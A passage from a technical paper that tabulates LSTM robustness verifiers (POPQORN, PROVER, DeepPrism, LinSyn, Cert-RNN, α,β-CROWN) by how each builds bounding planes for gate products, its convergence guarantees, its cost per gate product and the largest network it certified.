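The published running times come from different hardware, so the table instead lists the work each verifier does for one gate product at one value of $\epsilon$. "Two" means one calculation for the lower plane and one for the upper. The last column gives the size of the largest LSTM certified, with the task in brackets.

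| Method | Source of the planes | Proved about convergence | Work per gate product | Largest LSTM certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPQORN | Gradient descent on the coefficients | No guarantee for its search | Two iterative searches | 128 units, 4 frames (digits); 64 units (film reviews) |
| PROVER, single planes | Linear programme on 100 random points, then an exact shift | Volume approaches the optimum as samples increase; no rate given | Two linear programmes and at most 32 evaluations for the shifts | 4 layers of 256 units (motion sensors) |
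| PROVER, learned weights | Weighted average of five such planes | Nothing for the weights | Ten linear programmes, then up to 100 gradient steps per rival | 4 layers of 256 units (motion sensors) |
| DeepPrism, single planes | Linear programme that also penalises tilt | Results on volume and surface area, not on convergence | One joint linear programme and two shifts | 128 units, 4 frames (digits) |
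| LinSyn | Linear programme on evenly spaced points | No convergence result, but a solver proves each plane valid | Two linear programmes and at least two solver calls | 64 units (film reviews) |
| Cert-RNN | Formulas for parallel planes | Not applicable, since there is no search | One formula for the pair | 32 units, 7 frames (pen strokes) |
| α,β-CROWN | Formula planes for $xy$, with an optimised weight on each side | Nothing for the whole network | Lines for each factor, planes for $xy$ and shared gradient steps | 64 units, 4 frames (CIFAR-10) |
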